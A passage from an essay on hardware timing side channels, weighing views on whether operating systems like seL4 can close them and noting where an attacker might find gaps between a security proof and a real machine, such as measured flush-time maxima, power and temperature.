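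Some researchers who build search tools lean this way. Xu and colleagues conclude that side-channel risk can grow as automated tools explore more of a system. Weber and colleagues think it is hard to build detectors that cover all possible side channels. These conclusions are about listing channels or detecting their use, so they are much weaker evidence against a design that doesn't rely on recognizing attacks, such as Microreset, which clears everything the ISA doesn't require a core to keep.

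Gernot Heiser and others who work on seL4 take the opposing position that an operating system can close these channels if the hardware lets it divide or reset everything shared. Their argument applies to processors in general and doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. The history of Intel and AMD chips can't refute it, because those chips never met its conditions. Physical separation is simpler, because two machines with no hardware in common have no shared state to overlook.

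A very capable attacker facing a system with a security proof would look for places where the real machine departs from the proof's assumptions. The maximum time for a flush is an obvious target. Sethu, for example, based the padding for shared memory on the longest of 20,000 copies. If an unusually slow copy happened once in 100,000 tries, 20,000 tests would miss it about 82 percent of the time. An attacker who worked out what caused the slow copy could trigger it deliberately and use each overrun as a signal. A measured maximum is therefore much weaker than one the hardware's designers have proved.

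Power and temperature are another target, because the existing proofs don't cover them. An attacker might also look for a manufacturing flaw in the chip, or for a device on the machine that is missing from the model, like the display controller that disturbed Sethu's tests. Each of these gives the defender something specific to check.
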